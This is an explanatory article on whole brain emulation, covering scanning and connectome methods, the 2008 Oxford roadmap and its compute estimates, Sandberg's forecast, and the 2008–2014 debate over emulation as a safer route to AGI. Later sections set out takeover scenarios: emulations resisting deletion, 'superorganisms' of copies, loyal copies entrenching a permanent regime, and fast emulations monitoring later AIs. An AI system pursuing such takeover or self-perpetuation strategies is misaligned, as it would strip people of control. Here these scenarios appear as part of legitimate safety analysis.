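# Brain emulation advocacy groups and the AI safety case for funding emulation

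## What brain emulation is and why people want to fund it

Whole brain emulation (WBE) means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run a copy of it as software that behaves as that brain would. People in the field call the running copy an emulation or an upload. Nobody has yet made a convincing one, even of a worm with about 300 neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, guess that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on WBE. Since 2007, a few workshops, foundations and companies have tried to expand the field, and some people who worry about artificial intelligence have argued that emulation deserves funding as a safer route to digital minds than building them from scratch.

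Zanichelli and colleagues take their definition of "emulation," which is narrower than the everyday one, from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation only has to match what a system does, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal chain of causes behind it, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The Zanichelli team illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model would write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions. But a diary holds far less information than the brain of the person who wrote it, so the model would most likely invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

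Ordinary AI systems are simulations in this sense. Schons explains in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that a large language model starts with random parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's predictions fit the data. Despite the name "neural network", nothing in the finished network corresponds to a neuron in a real brain.

Brain-inspired models sit somewhere in between, since they borrow from biology but don't copy an individual brain. One model of about 52,000 neurons from the mouse visual cortex has connections that its builders inferred from many separate experiments, so it resembles mouse cortex in general rather than the cortex of a particular mouse. Making such a model larger doesn't turn it into an emulation. A team under the mathematician Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University has run a model with as many neurons as a human brain, using an MRI scan of Feng's own head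 as a guide. But MRI works at a scale of about a millimetre, and a cubic millimetre of brain holds tens of thousands of neurons, so the scan could not show which neurons connect to each other.

The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, sets minimum requirements for calling a model a brain emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of their connections, distinguish cell types and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, and how faithful it is remains a separate question.

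### From tissue to running software

Making an emulation takes six steps: preserving the brain, imaging it, tracing the wiring, working out how each neuron and synapse behaves, running the model, and checking it against the original.

Preservation has to happen at death. Technicians pump chemicals through the brain's blood vessels to fix its structure in place, then remove the brain. With a laboratory animal, researchers can first record the living brain's activity, which they can't do after preservation.

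The imaging has to capture synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and nerve fibres. Synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres wide, and the thinnest fibres are about 50 nanometres. Researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. An ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish two points less than about 250 nanometres apart.

Electron microscopy gets past that limit by using a beam of electrons instead of light. Electromagnetic lenses focus the beam to a point a few nanometres across. Technicians first stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal to make cell membranes stand out. Each image covers only a very thin layer, so some laboratories cut the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image them one by one. Others image the exposed face of a solid block, shave it off with a diamond knife or an ion beam, and image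 the next. Software then stacks the images into a volume. The fastest machines split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan in parallel. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of these machines would still have to run continuously for about four years to image a mouse brain.

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope can resolve finer detail. A technician soaks a thin slice of fixed brain in the ingredients of a swellable gel, lets the gel set, loosens the proteins that hold the tissue together, and adds water. The gel swells evenly in all directions and carries the tissue's molecules with it. In one protocol the swelling is about 24-fold, so two points 15 nanometres apart end up 360 nanometres apart, which an ordinary microscope can separate. Antibodies in expanded tissue can also mark particular proteins and so show whether a synapse excites or inhibits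 its target, whereas electron microscopy shows a synapse's shape but very little of its chemistry. For now, expansion microscopy is slow. A 2025 demonstration in mouse tissue, with a method called LICONN, imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours, perhaps a tenth of the pace of the fastest electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute this to the team's standard microscope and expect faster optics to close the gap.

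Both methods destroy the brain. Fixation ends all activity in the tissue. Electron microscopy then requires slicing the brain or burning it away layer by layer, while expansion turns each slice into a swollen gel. Scanners that leave their subject alive have far too low a resolution. Anyone who hoped to be uploaded would have to give up their original brain, with no second attempt if the scan went wrong. Researchers also couldn't go back to measure how a puzzling neuron had behaved in life.

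The third step turns the images into a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the synapses that join them. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from one to the next. A nerve fibre only a millimetre long can run through 50,000 images, and a single error may split a neuron in two or fuse it with a neighbour. People then have to find and correct these errors, which is called proofreading. Schons estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a complex mouse neuron. AI tools are quickly reducing that time. One system, PATHFINDER, raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. Another approach would give every neuron its own molecular barcode so that software could match up the pieces of a neuron that had been split by mistake, though nobody can yet do this across a whole brain.

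A finished connectome shows which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how easily each neuron fires, how strong a single contact is or how fast a cell adds up its inputs. Modellers have to supply those numbers. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, tested how much they matter in circuits including the mushroom body, a part of the fly brain that learns to link odours with reward or punishment. Liu compared a model built on the measured wiring with versions whose wiring was partly shuffled. When each version used the settings that suited it best, retention accuracy was 0.09 higher with the real wiring. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with independent measurements, it was 0.09 lower with the real wiring, and at the mix of active cells that imaging of flies suggests, the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all. Because flies do learn, Liu attributes this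 failure to the model rather than the wiring. Other findings held whatever the settings. For example, a compass-like circuit that tracks the fly's heading always needed its real layout.

Structure gives some clues to function. In one region of mouse cortex, for example, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues want to learn many more such relations in small animals, where researchers can record activity and map wiring in the same brain, and then apply them to mammals, where whole-brain recording may remain infeasible. The first datasets that combine activity and wiring now exist. *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* (Chen 2026) describes a larval zebrafish whose brain activity the team recorded during several visual and swimming tasks before imaging the same brain at synaptic resolution.

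Learning and memory depend on plasticity rules, which govern how neurons and synapses change with activity. These rules are harder to determine. A connectome captures synapses at one moment, so it contains the results of past learning but not the rules that produced them. In one well-studied rule, a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker when the order is reversed. Real synapses also respond to bursts and to the rate of firing, and their lasting changes unfold over hours or days through chains of molecular events that are difficult to watch in living tissue. Without the right rules, an emulation might respond sensibly to its surroundings but never form a new memory.

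Running the model means choosing how much biology to compute. The simplest common scheme treats a neuron as a leaky store of charge that fires at a threshold and resets, which takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. Equations that track the cell's ion channels separately take hundreds or more. Nobody knows how much detail is enough, so every hardware estimate depends on an assumption about it. On simplified assumptions, Zanichelli and colleagues find that a fly brain fits on a single graphics processor and that a human brain would need a cluster on the scale of those that train the largest AI models. Arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle. Feng's model ran on about 14,000 processors at one 120th of natural speed, largely because of the time spent moving data between them. A brain emulation also needs at least a simulated body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

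There are two broad proposals for the last step, checking the emulation. One is to compare neural activity. The ZAPBench benchmark gives a model ten seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons and scores its prediction of the next thirty seconds. The other is to compare behaviour, by testing whether an observer could tell the virtual animal from the real one. Schons wrote in October 2025 that every existing model failed the behavioural test. A human emulation would be harder to check than these animal models, because recordings in people usually reach only hundreds of single neurons, which leaves little besides behaviour to compare.

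### The five usual targets

Most of the work concerns five species, whose neuron counts differ enormously. The counts here are the round figures from the web edition of the 2025 report.

| Animal | Neurons | Complete connectome in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Yes, about ten |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Draft, with proofreading unfinished |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Yes, of both sexes |
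| Mouse | about 70 million | No |
| Human | about 86 billion | No |

The FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 proofread neurons, in October 2024. In June 2026, AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* reported that a team led from Harvard and Princeton had mapped an adult fly's entire central nervous system. A map of a male fly followed in September. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as the first finished map of a whole male central nervous system, and Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports more than 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord together.

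Work on the zebrafish is nearly as advanced. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a joint project with Harvard and Google, has a draft covering about 140,000 neurons in a six-day-old larva, somewhat more than the round figure usually given. The project team expects proofreading to take about 35 person-years in total. Harvard and Google have also released a separate larval dataset with 187,053 cell bodies, which outside researchers can help proofread.

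Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, from September 2026, describes the male fly map as the largest brain map to date, so no mouse or human brain had been fully mapped by then. As of 2025, the largest densely mapped piece of either brain was about one cubic millimetre, roughly 0.2 percent of a mouse brain and less than 0.0001 percent of a human one. Proofreaders had fully corrected only about 100 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, reported scientists' estimates that full emulations would take three to eight years for the zebrafish and the fly, and a few decades for a human. One of the institute's investigators co-wrote the 2025 report, so these forecasts come from inside the field.

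### Three reasons to pay for it

Advocates of emulation don't all want the same thing from it, and what would count as success differs accordingly.

Some people hope to survive death through emulation. If memories and personality lie in the physical structure of the brain, a sufficiently exact copy might preserve them. Schons grants that such a model could in theory include a person's memories, personality and consciousness, but adds that nobody knows how accurate it would need to be. Survival is the most demanding of the aims because it requires the person's own complete brain, in good condition, and a copy that really is that person, which no scan can establish.

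Emulation could be useful for neuroscience and medicine without copying any particular person's brain. Researchers could run experiments on a digital brain that they cannot run on scarce living tissue. The Allen Institute says this might help scientists better understand Alzheimer's disease, ALS and addiction, and do early testing of new drugs. Even a good model of a fly's brain or part of a mouse's would be useful.

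Unlike the other motives for funding emulation, AI safety comes with a deadline. Emulation could serve as an alternative route only if it arrived before artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across almost all cognitive work. The intuition is that a copy of a human brain would start out with human values and ways of thinking, while nobody knows how to make sure that a mind built from scratch would have them. On this view, if powerful digital minds are coming anyway, the first ones should be emulated people.

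## The 2007 Oxford workshop and the 2008 roadmap

On 26 and 27 May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied humanity's long-term prospects, held a workshop on whole brain emulation. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* page, the organisers held it because they thought emulation could have very large consequences and looked achievable by extending existing technology. A year later two members of the institute, Sandberg and Bostrom, published *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which people in the field call the roadmap. It combined a white paper circulated before the meeting with additions from the participants.

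"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" thanks thirteen workshop participants by name. The invited experts covered computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology. Bruce McCormick, to whose memory the roadmap is dedicated, worked on a microscope that cuts and images brain tissue in a single pass. Ralph Merkle had estimated the brain's computing capacity from its energy use. The economist Robin Hanson had been writing since 1994 about what copyable brains would do to an economy. Two of the neuroscientists later co-founded advocacy groups. Randal Koene co-founded Carboncopies, which promotes emulation, and Kenneth Hayworth co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes brain preservation.

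The workshop did not cover the social and economic effects of emulation, theory of mind, personal identity or ethics. Sandberg and Bostrom thought those discussions would go better once people understood the brain more fully, and expected later workshops to take them up. Their list of reasons to pursue emulation includes neuroscience, economic impact, "digital immortality" and tests of philosophical ideas, but not AI safety. They also counted it as a benefit that partial results might help engineers build AI, a prospect that some people who worry about AI now see as a danger.

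The roadmap rests on the idea that you can copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. You need a database of its parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. Suppose rhythmic firing across many neurons turns out to matter for perception. If the rhythm arises from the properties of individual neurons, a correct model of those neurons will produce it, even if the modellers didn't know to look for it.

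### How much detail is enough

John Fiala, another participant, proposed a series of levels of detail for modeling a brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it into eleven levels. Level 1 treats the brain as a set of functional modules, much as early AI programs did. Level 2 models brain regions and the links between them, and level 3 models the average activity of populations of neurons. Level 4 models individual neurons that fire. Level 5 adds the electrical state of each small compartment of a neuron, including its ion channels, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Levels 7 to 9 add proteins, gene expression and the arrangement of protein complexes. Level 10 models single molecules, and level 11 uses quantum mechanics.

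A level 1 model would need little computing power, but building one requires knowing what every part of the brain computes, which nobody does. The physics is much better understood at the most detailed levels, but the amounts of data and computing become impractically large. The middle levels looked like the best compromise. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything ion channels and chemical signals inside cells contribute would probably take level 6 or a more detailed level.

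In an informal poll, attendees generally agreed that levels 4 to 6 would suffice. Two people were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought that early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 or 9. For levels 4 to 6, the group agreed on a scanning resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. These were informed guesses by people interested enough in emulation to attend, and there was no working emulation to check them against.

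Sandberg and Bostrom also considered features of the brain that might change the estimate. They thought an emulation would very likely need undiscovered neurotransmitters and ion channels, but that these would be easy to add once known. It might also need glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells. Including glia in fine detail would raise storage at least tenfold, but would add less to the computing load because glia act slowly.

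A few possibilities would have been far more damaging. If a person's identity depended on the brain's ongoing electrical activity, scanning dead tissue would lose it. Sandberg and Bostrom rated this very unlikely, because people have recovered after nearly drowning in cold water, even though their brain activity temporarily stopped. They also rated quantum computation in the brain very unlikely. By one published estimate, quantum states there would break down about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons operate.

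### The computing and storage estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the processing an emulation would need by multiplying the number of things to update by the operations per update and the updates per second. They then extended price trends to find when a million dollars would buy that much computing. The earlier date in each range below assumes that processing per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years, based on supercomputer prices. The later date assumes it takes 6.4 years to grow that much, based on the trend for ordinary computers.

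| Level | Assumed work for a human brain | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Processing affordable at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron populations | 1 operation for each of 10¹³ connections, 100 times a second | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 to 2023 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10 operations for each of 10¹⁵ connections, 1,000 times a second | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 1,000 operations for each of 10¹⁵ compartments, 10,000 times a second | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 to 2068 |
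| 6. Metabolome | 1,000 operations for each of 10¹⁸ concentrations, 10,000 times a second | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044 to 2087 |
| 10. Single molecules | 1,000 operations for each of 10²⁵ molecules, 10¹⁵ times a second | 10⁴³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 to 2201 |

The level 4 inputs multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed total. On these trends, correcting the total would make the dates four to six years later.

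The memory estimates come from similar arithmetic. At level 4, each connection takes eight bytes, four to record what it connects and four for its current state. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy enough memory for levels 4 and 5 by 2019, and for level 6 by 2029.

A billion-dollar project could buy the required processing power 11 years earlier on the fast trend and 19 years earlier on the slow one. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, with emulation of simple mammals one to two decades sooner. On the slow trend, only the billion-dollar project would get there before mid-century, in about 2049.

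All these dates refer only to when somebody could afford the hardware to run an emulation, assuming they already had one.

### The assumptions, and what would refute them

Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to avoid the hand-waving common in discussions of unbuilt technologies, so they adopted a rule from the writer Nick Szabo, who had argued that anyone proposing such a technology should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them. The roadmap lists six assumptions about computation and neuroscience. Its text describes what would count against two of them, computability and scale separation, and the remaining tests in the table follow from the assumptions' definitions.

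| Assumption | What it means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | A computer can calculate everything in brain activity that affects behaviour | A mental ability that no program could have, or emulations that keep failing for no other discoverable reason |
| Non-organicism | Knowing the parts and how they interact is enough | Correct parts, correctly connected, that still don't act like a brain |
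| Scale separation | Below some scale, finer details stop mattering | Models whose behaviour keeps changing in important ways at every added level of detail |
| Component tractability | Scientists can understand the parts at that scale well enough to model them | A type of neuron or synapse that nobody can predict even with full measurements |
| Simulation tractability | A practical computer can run the model | Evidence that the necessary level is beyond any machine people could build |
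| Brain-centredness | The brain and some parts of the body are enough | Emulations that behave properly only with the whole body included |

The feasibility of whole brain emulation depends most on scale separation. An engineer can predict what a computer will do from its logic operations, without tracking electrons, because the two operate on very different scales. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so predicting a turbulent flow requires simulating its smallest eddies. Nobody knows for certain whether the brain is more like the computer or the fluid. Stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change an animal's decision, so small disturbances in the brain occasionally grow into large ones. If there is no usable scale below which the brain's details can be ignored, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

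Brain-centredness is also a questionable assumption, because neurons in the spinal cord learn too. An emulation fitted with a generic spinal cord might spend subjective months effectively paralysed while it adapted. Sandberg and Bostrom didn't think this would threaten personal identity, and scanning the cord too would add very little work.

A November 2008 review on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities praised the idea of scale separation but doubted computability. People can see that some processes will go on forever, whereas no program can decide this for every possible case. The reviewer suggested that people may grasp meaning in a similar non-computable way, but admitted that this was an intuition rather than a rigorous case. The intuition is weak, because programs can also recognise many endless processes and nobody has shown that people can recognise all of them.

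A failed emulation wouldn't show which assumption was wrong, and the cause might be bad data instead. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore proposed starting with small systems that researchers can check independently, such as the retina. Emulations of a worm, an insect or snail, a mouse and a larger mammal would come before a human one. For the insect or snail, they suggested training the animal before scanning it, then testing whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned.

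Hanson, who took part in the workshop and so was not a neutral reviewer, called the report "a major milestone" on the blog Overcoming Bias and described emulation as the most likely route to artificial intelligence.

### Sandberg's forecast

The roadmap's dates left out how long the scanning and neuroscience would take. Sandberg (2014) tried to include those times in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. His model drew the uncertain quantities at random for each of 100,000 scenarios and counted the outcomes. In each scenario, emulation arrived once hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

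The inputs were as follows:

- The level of detail required was centred near level 5, following the workshop's consensus.
- The computing budget was between $1 million and $1 billion.
- Computing power followed past trends but eventually levelled off.
- Serious work on scanning began at some point in the next 30 years, and typically took about ten years to succeed.
- The neuroscience started at the same time, with a much wider spread (a standard deviation of 30 years), because Sandberg found it the hardest part to estimate.

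Among the scenarios in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 percent had emulation before 2040. In a fifth of all scenarios, hardware never became good enough. Sandberg assumed that scientists could find a way to turn scans into working models, so these figures leave out the chance that they can't.

The results are sensitive to the hardware data. An older dataset gave a median of 2059, but with it hardware never became sufficient in 51 percent of scenarios. Hanson, again on Overcoming Bias, objected that it was implausible for computing costs to stop falling for good within decades, or for project budgets never to grow. His objection is a good reason to doubt the scenarios in which emulation never arrives. But a later version of the paper included a run with no floor on computing costs, and this pushed the median back to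 2115, because the new curve followed the slow long-run trend and missed the speed-up after 2000.

Sandberg also found that hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56 percent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Which one comes last affects how much warning society would get. If it is hardware, people will see emulations of increasingly complex animals for years before the first human emulation. If it is neuroscience, computers will already be cheap when the breakthrough comes, and a great many emulations could follow almost at once.

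Sandberg advised treating the predictions with great caution because the inputs were largely his own guesses. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI could speed up the neuroscience, which the roadmap had raised six years earlier. The median prediction of 2064 is still roughly in line with the "few decades" that scientists gave the Allen Institute in 2026, but that estimate is also based on judgement.

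### What the roadmap got right and wrong

Zanichelli and colleagues reassessed the field in 2025 and kept the roadmap's plan of working up from small animals. They couldn't settle its biggest question, which is how much detail an emulation needs. The roadmap's estimates range from 10¹⁵ operations per second at level 3 to 10³⁰ at level 9, and Zanichelli and colleagues still regard hardware requirements as "radically uncertain".

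The slower of the two price trends has been fairly accurate. It predicted that a billion-dollar project could buy level 4 processing in 2023, while the faster trend predicted 2008. In 2024 the American supercomputer El Capitan reached about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for such machines.

Memory has been more disappointing. Sandberg left it out of the 2014 model because he expected computers to have enough memory many years before they had enough processing power. But the El Capitan supercomputer has about 5,400 terabytes, less than the roadmap's requirement for level 4. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of moving data to and from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. For mammal-sized brains, memory and those links are now the main hardware limits.

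Sandberg and Bostrom's more serious mistake in 2008 was to expect computing power and funding for scanning facilities to be the main constraints on large-scale work. They saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation straight away. But Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has around 300, and its wiring diagram dates from 1986. If computing power were the obstacle, somebody would have made a convincing digital worm long ago.

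Modellers lack the experimental data to set each neuron's parameters. The best worm recordings capture about half the neurons for a few minutes while the animal is held still, and less than a third when it crawls, partly because no algorithm can keep track of its twisting body. Schons puts the best coverage at about 80 percent of neurons in the zebrafish larva, 2 percent in the mouse, 1 percent in the fruit fly and almost none in humans. Recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, but Zanichelli and colleagues still describe models as "severely data-constrained". Even a complete recording might not be enough, because different parameter settings can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and see how the others respond. Carboncopies, which reviewed the roadmap in 2019 and continues to update it, reports that such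 functional data remain hard to collect from living brains.

Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated part of this. They noted that the worm's wiring was known but its neurons' electrical behaviour was not, and they listed measuring function from images among the areas most in need of support. They also asked how much of a neuron's behaviour researchers could infer from a scan alone. That question has become more important because recording every neuron in a living mammal may never be feasible.

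The change of bottleneck also affects how much extra funding would help. Sandberg and Bostrom expected more money to speed up progress fairly easily if computing or scanning was the limit, but much less if understanding was. Funders can buy more microscopes, and preserved tissue can be stored for years before it is scanned. Working out from the scans how neurons behave is a research problem, and a larger budget might not solve it before AGI arrives.

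## The first debate over emulation as a safer route to advanced AI, 2008 to 2014

Soon after the 2008 roadmap appeared, people worried about AI began to ask whether it would be safer to develop emulation first. They discussed this mostly at the Future of Humanity Institute and at the Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation that studied the risks of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a 2011 conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Anna Salamon reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. The vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI.

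Most participants in the debate expected decades to prepare. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled people at an Oxford conference that January and received 35 responses. The median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2050.

### Why emulation first looked safer

Salamon gave the fullest early version of the case in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. She argued that because people already know a great deal about human psychology, they could decide in advance whom to emulate and what rules emulations should live under, but could not do the same for an AI whose design didn't exist yet.

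Salamon also thought that emulations could allow more time for safety work. Suppose the leading country in an arms race was four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If it developed emulations first and ran them at a thousand times human speed, the emulations would have four thousand years of thinking time, which they could use to develop safety measures. Fast emulations would also find it easier to monitor later, less humanlike AIs. And because emulations would think faster as their computers sped up, the computers would never seem faster to them. Salamon expected this to favour careful theory over brute force in AI design.

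The four thousand years depend on plenty of spare hardware and on the leader choosing to spend the time on safety. Anyone else with emulations could use them to build AI just as fast and recklessly. Emulation therefore helps most if cautious people control most of the early emulations, and Salamon's argument gives no particular reason to expect that they would.

### Hanson's copied workers and Shulman's superorganisms

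Robin Hanson expected emulations to matter mainly as workers. In his 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First" and in later writing, he worked through what happens when employers can copy their staff. As long as a skilled emulation earns more than the rent on its computer, somebody can profit by making another copy. Copying lowers wages and raises computer rents until emulations earn just enough to pay for their own hardware. Biological people couldn't live on such wages and would need other income, such as returns on investments.

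Hanson expected this economy to grow extremely fast. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives Hanson's historical estimates behind this view. The world economy doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Growth sped up roughly 250-fold with the move to farming and 140-fold with the move to industry. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of about two weeks. Two past jumps are weak evidence for a third, but copyable workers could plausibly cause one.

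In late 2008 Hanson debated the pace of such a change online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute. The collected posts include Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom" and two replies by Shulman. Hanson expected a rapid transition that many competitors would share in. Shulman thought the first team to succeed might keep its emulations to itself and set copies of its best researchers to work on improving them. He also doubted that the labour market Hanson described could stay peaceful. Whenever a more productive emulation appeared, older ones would be unable to pay their rent, and eviction would mean deletion. Emulations would be faster and far more numerous than the people enforcing the evictions, and Shulman saw little reason to expect them to submit.

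In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) asked which emulations would win this competition. He answered that the winners would be superorganisms, his term for groups of related copies whose members were willing to be deleted for the group's shared aims.

Superorganisms gain their advantage by copying and deleting emulations freely. People work much better than usual when they are rested and focused. An employer could save an emulation at its best moment, run a new copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour. The larger gains would come from experiments on education. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. An emulation that cared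 mainly about its own survival would try to escape such treatment.

Few people today would volunteer for deletion, but a few would be enough because they could be copied without limit. Shulman pointed to a survey of philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives. Someone who holds this view might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

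The same willingness would change war. Shulman imagined an attack that completely destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90 percent of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism might consider the attack worthwhile because it could replace its losses on new hardware.

Shulman thought that copying loyal emulations could either raise or lower existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A ruler could staff an army, police force and bureaucracy with copies of one loyal mind, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its loyalties drifted. That could produce a totalitarian state that never fell. But rival powers could use the same technique to enforce treaties. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and regularly resetting the teams would stop them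 from carrying secrets home. Such treaties might prevent competition from forcing emulations to accept any change to their minds that raised productivity, however risky, until nothing people value was left in them. Since either outcome was possible, Shulman advised selecting and testing the first emulations with great care.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He and Shulman disagreed mainly about how far copying would solve coordination problems. Hanson thought large-scale coordination is hard, which makes a takeover by one group less likely. Shulman's mechanism deals well with one obstacle, people's differing goals, but it does less about the difficulty of directing a billion workers who know different things, even if they all want the same outcome.

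### The second transition and the 2011 workshop

Salamon argued that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. She therefore described a world with emulations as unstable, because it would lead either to AGI or to a lasting halt in research. She judged emulation mainly by whether it would improve the odds of AGI going well, and she thought it probably would.

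She was less sure that anyone could make emulation come first. Extra money would do little to speed up computer hardware, and she thought neuroscience was a likelier bottleneck than brain imaging. But progress in all three would also help people who wanted to build brain-like AI. A funder would need to know whether the money would speed up emulation more than brain-like AI.

The Singularity Institute put the question to a group of experts at a two-day workshop after its 2011 summit. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote the report, which the institute published in 2012. The group thought neuromorphic AI, meaning AI built from partial knowledge of how brains compute, would probably arrive before emulation. It also put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14 percent if AI built from scratch came first, so confidence in that alternative was not why its members opposed emulation.

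The participants' best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, because they thought that work on it would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how it had gathered the experts' opinions. For the same reason, the institute didn't want to accelerate ordinary AI research either. It favoured differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. This approach was compatible with supporting any parts of emulation research that would contribute little to neuromorphic AI.

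Some readers of the report doubted that neuromorphic AI would be so easy to build. Knowing how a transistor works doesn't tell anyone how to write an intelligent program, and knowing how a neuron works might not either. But the comparison is inexact, because evolution has already arranged neurons into an intelligent system that engineers can study, and they could imitate one of its simpler parts without waiting for the whole.

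### Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom brought these considerations together in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, in a passage that *Superintelligence 27* summarises for an online reading group. His argument runs as follows:

1. Getting emulation first might have three benefits. People would understand an emulation's abilities better than an AI's, it might inherit human motives, and the transition might be slower.
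2. Each benefit is uncertain. Familiarity with human minds doesn't tell anyone how an emulation would behave once somebody had modified it to be smarter. Human motives would carry over only if the copy was accurate, and human motives are not always good.
3. Paying for emulation research might produce neuromorphic AI instead. Researchers would learn some of the brain's methods before they could copy a whole person. Bostrom considered this an especially dangerous kind of AI, since it could be powerful without being either well understood or humanlike in its values.
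4. If emulation did come first, somebody would probably still build AI later. The world would then have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one.
5. Emulation first is therefore better only if it makes the later arrival of AI safer by enough to outweigh the danger of the emulations themselves.

The third step matters most to a funder because it separates wanting emulation to come first from wanting to fund emulation research. Bostrom made the point fairly bluntly that same year in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation. He expected a crude emulation with a "distorted human-ish mind" to appear before a faithful one, and he thought that even before researchers achieved the crude version, their efforts "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI." Critics of emulation funding were still making a version of this argument in 2026.

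An example with invented probabilities shows how the spillover can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 50 percent if conventional AI comes first and 25 percent if neuromorphic AI does. If emulation comes first, suppose the world has an 80 percent chance of surviving the arrival of emulations safely, and then a 75 percent chance of surviving the later arrival of AI. The combined chance is 60 percent, so emulation is the safest of the three routes before counting the spillover.

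Suppose a research program changes which technology comes first in 10 of every 100 possible futures, and conventional AI would otherwise have come first in all 10. A future that switches to emulation gains 10 percentage points, while one that switches to neuromorphic AI loses 25.

| Futures that switch to emulation | Futures that switch to neuromorphic AI | Change in the overall chance of a good outcome |
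|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +1.0 percentage points |
| 8 | 2 | +0.3 |
| 7 | 3 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.75 |

The program does harm if more than about 29 percent of the futures it changes lead to neuromorphic AI, even though emulation is still the safest technology to get first. Much of this sensitivity comes from the risk in the second transition, when AI arrives after emulation. If emulations were certain to handle that transition well, the emulation route would have an 80 percent chance of success, and the program would help unless the share leading to neuromorphic AI exceeded about 55 percent.

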